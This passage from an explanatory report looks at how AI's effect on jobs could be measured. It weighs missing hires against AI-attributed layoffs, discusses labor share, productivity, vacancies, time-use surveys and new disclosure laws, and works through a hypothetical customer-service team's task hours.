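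White-collar employment has dropped by about 700,000 since April 2023, which accounts for less than half of the 1.5 million-job gap. The other 800,000 are jobs that employers would have added since then if employment had followed the trend line, so the estimate is sensitive to that line. If growth since 2019 would have been half a percentage point a year slower than the trend even without AI, perhaps because the workforce is aging, the gap shrinks by about 1.1 million jobs.

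The researchers say that most of the missing workers were never hired, which agrees with the payroll data. They caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. This kind of estimate measures how far employment has fallen behind a trend, but it can't identify the cause.

The two totals can include the same jobs, so it would be wrong to add them or to treat their ratio, about seven to one, as the ratio of missing hires to AI layoffs. If a bank lays off 100 analysts, blames AI and doesn't replace them, both totals include those 100 jobs. If it lays them off and hires 100 other people, only the layoff total includes the lost jobs. Goldman's model, which tries to include hiring, put the net loss at about 11,000 jobs a month in June, a little over twice the average number of layoffs attributed to AI.

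### Labor share, output per hour, vacancies and time use

A falling *labor share* was a useful sign of earlier automation when economists compared industries, but the national figure is probably too broad to show AI's effects so far. If the 1.5 million missing workers would have earned one and a half times the average wage, their pay would be about 1.4% of all pay. With output unchanged, losing it would lower a labor share of 60% to about 59.2%, and an ordinary change in profits can move the share as much.

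Output per hour should rise when AI takes over work, but it can rise by the same amount whether or not workers lose their jobs. It rises by 25% if 100 people use AI to serve 25% more customers, and also if 20 of them are dismissed and the other 80 use AI to serve the original number. It also rises in a recession if firms dismiss their least productive staff, and statisticians struggle to measure the output of a legal department or a help desk.

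Vacancies are closer to the hiring decision. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in industries where AI is common, but hardly changed in the economy as a whole. Fortune (2026) reported that PwC's analysis of more than a billion advertisements found that entry-level jobs in exposed occupations increasingly demand more advanced skills. An employer can therefore close a job to beginners while still advertising it. AI also makes advertisements easier to write, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite evidence that employers now post more jobs they have little intention of filling.

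Surveys of how workers spend their time come closest to measuring tasks. They can show that an accountant now spends two hours a week on invoices instead of ten. But they miss the accountant the firm decided not to hire, and comparisons between AI users and non-users are easy to misread. The analytics company ActivTrak found that AI users work 90 minutes more per day. In *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, Wilkins (2026) treats this as a sign that AI adds work. It may, but people with too much to do may also be the most likely to try AI.

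### Official moves to collect better data

Three American states now require companies to disclose when AI is behind layoffs, according to Giella. These disclosures will provide official records where researchers now have to make some guesses from press releases. But they rely on the employer's explanation and cover only people who already had jobs.

New York's legislature went further by passing the AI Labor Information Act, which would require private employers to report how AI affects their workforce and business practices. The bill was awaiting Governor Kathy Hochul's signature in late August 2026, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). Reports on the whole workforce could include jobs that a company left unfilled, which layoff notices cannot include.

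Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026) reported that a bipartisan pair of senators was pushing in July for more and better data on AI and work. According to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*, a bill Senator Ron Wyden introduced in October would double unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumps. The choice of data matters for such a bill because a hiring slowdown can leave the jobless rate low for a long time. Young people who have never worked usually don't qualify for benefits anyway.

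### A better measure

A measure of replacement would have to link four records for the same group of workers:

- the hours each task takes, and whether a person or AI does it, before the firm adopts AI and again afterwards;
- the firm's use of AI for each of those tasks;
- the amount and quality of what the group produces;
- the later jobs and pay of everyone who was in the group at the start.

The Danish data come closest to showing whether AI is replacing workers. They link AI use and new tasks to people's jobs and pay, but the first survey took place a year after ChatGPT appeared, too late to record how people worked before ChatGPT. The firms' financial records stop in 2022, so they can't show what happened to output afterward.

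An imaginary customer-service team has 100 people who each work 40 hours a week. A year after the company starts using AI, the team handles 10% more requests. In the table, AI's hours are the time people would have needed to do the same work at their old speed.

| Task | Hours a week before | Hours of work a year later | Done by AI | Done by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine questions | 2,000 | 2,200 | 1,300 | 900 |
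| Difficult cases | 1,200 | 1,320 | 0 | 1,320 |
| Notes on each call | 800 | 880 | 700 | 180 |
| Checking and correcting the AI (new) | 0 | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| Total | 4,000 | 4,800 | 2,000 | 2,800 |

People now do 2,800 hours of work, enough for 70 full-time jobs. In jobs, the change is:

100 + 10 (more requests) − 50 (tasks transferred) + 10 (new tasks) = 70

The company laid off 8 people and didn't refill the posts of another 22 who quit or retired. It also never created the 10 posts that the extra requests would once have required. Each of the usual statistics would record only some of these changes.

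| Statistic | Result for this team |
|---|---|
| Layoffs attributed to AI | 8, or 0 if the company gives another reason |
| Change in employment | −30 |
| Jobs missing compared with growth in requests | 40 |
| Output per hour worked | +57% |
| Tasks transferred to AI | equal to 50 jobs |
| New tasks for people | equal to 10 jobs |

A disclosure rule might miss even the 8, because federal law generally requires advance notice only when an employer lays off at least 50 people at one site. Robot density would be zero throughout.

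The number of jobs lost to AI depends on what would have happened without it. If the extra requests would have come anyway, the team would have grown to 110 instead of shrinking to 70, and AI eliminated 40 jobs. If customers asked more questions only because the answers came faster, the team would have stayed at 100 and the loss is 30. If budgets were tight and similar teams without AI shrank by 5%, the team would have shrunk to 95 and the loss is 25. Those similar teams should belong to companies that don't compete with this one, because its AI might also have caused job losses at competitors.

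The figure of 50 jobs' worth of transferred tasks doesn't change with any of these assumptions, which is the main advantage of recording tasks directly. It does depend on the quality of AI's work, so if a customer reopens a request that AI had closed, that work belongs in the column for people.

Researchers could then use tax records to follow the 30 people who left. The time they take to find work is worth recording, since Goldman's research suggests that workers displaced by technology need about five weeks longer, according to Lichtenberg's *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (2026). The people the company would have hired are harder to follow because they were never on its payroll. The nearest substitute is to track recent applicants, or school leavers in the same town, and compare them with similar people in places where employers adopted AI later.

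Customer service is an easy case because the software already logs who closed each request. Law firms have no such log, so a statistical office would have to ask a sample of lawyers to keep a diary of their tasks before their firms adopt AI, and again a year or two later.
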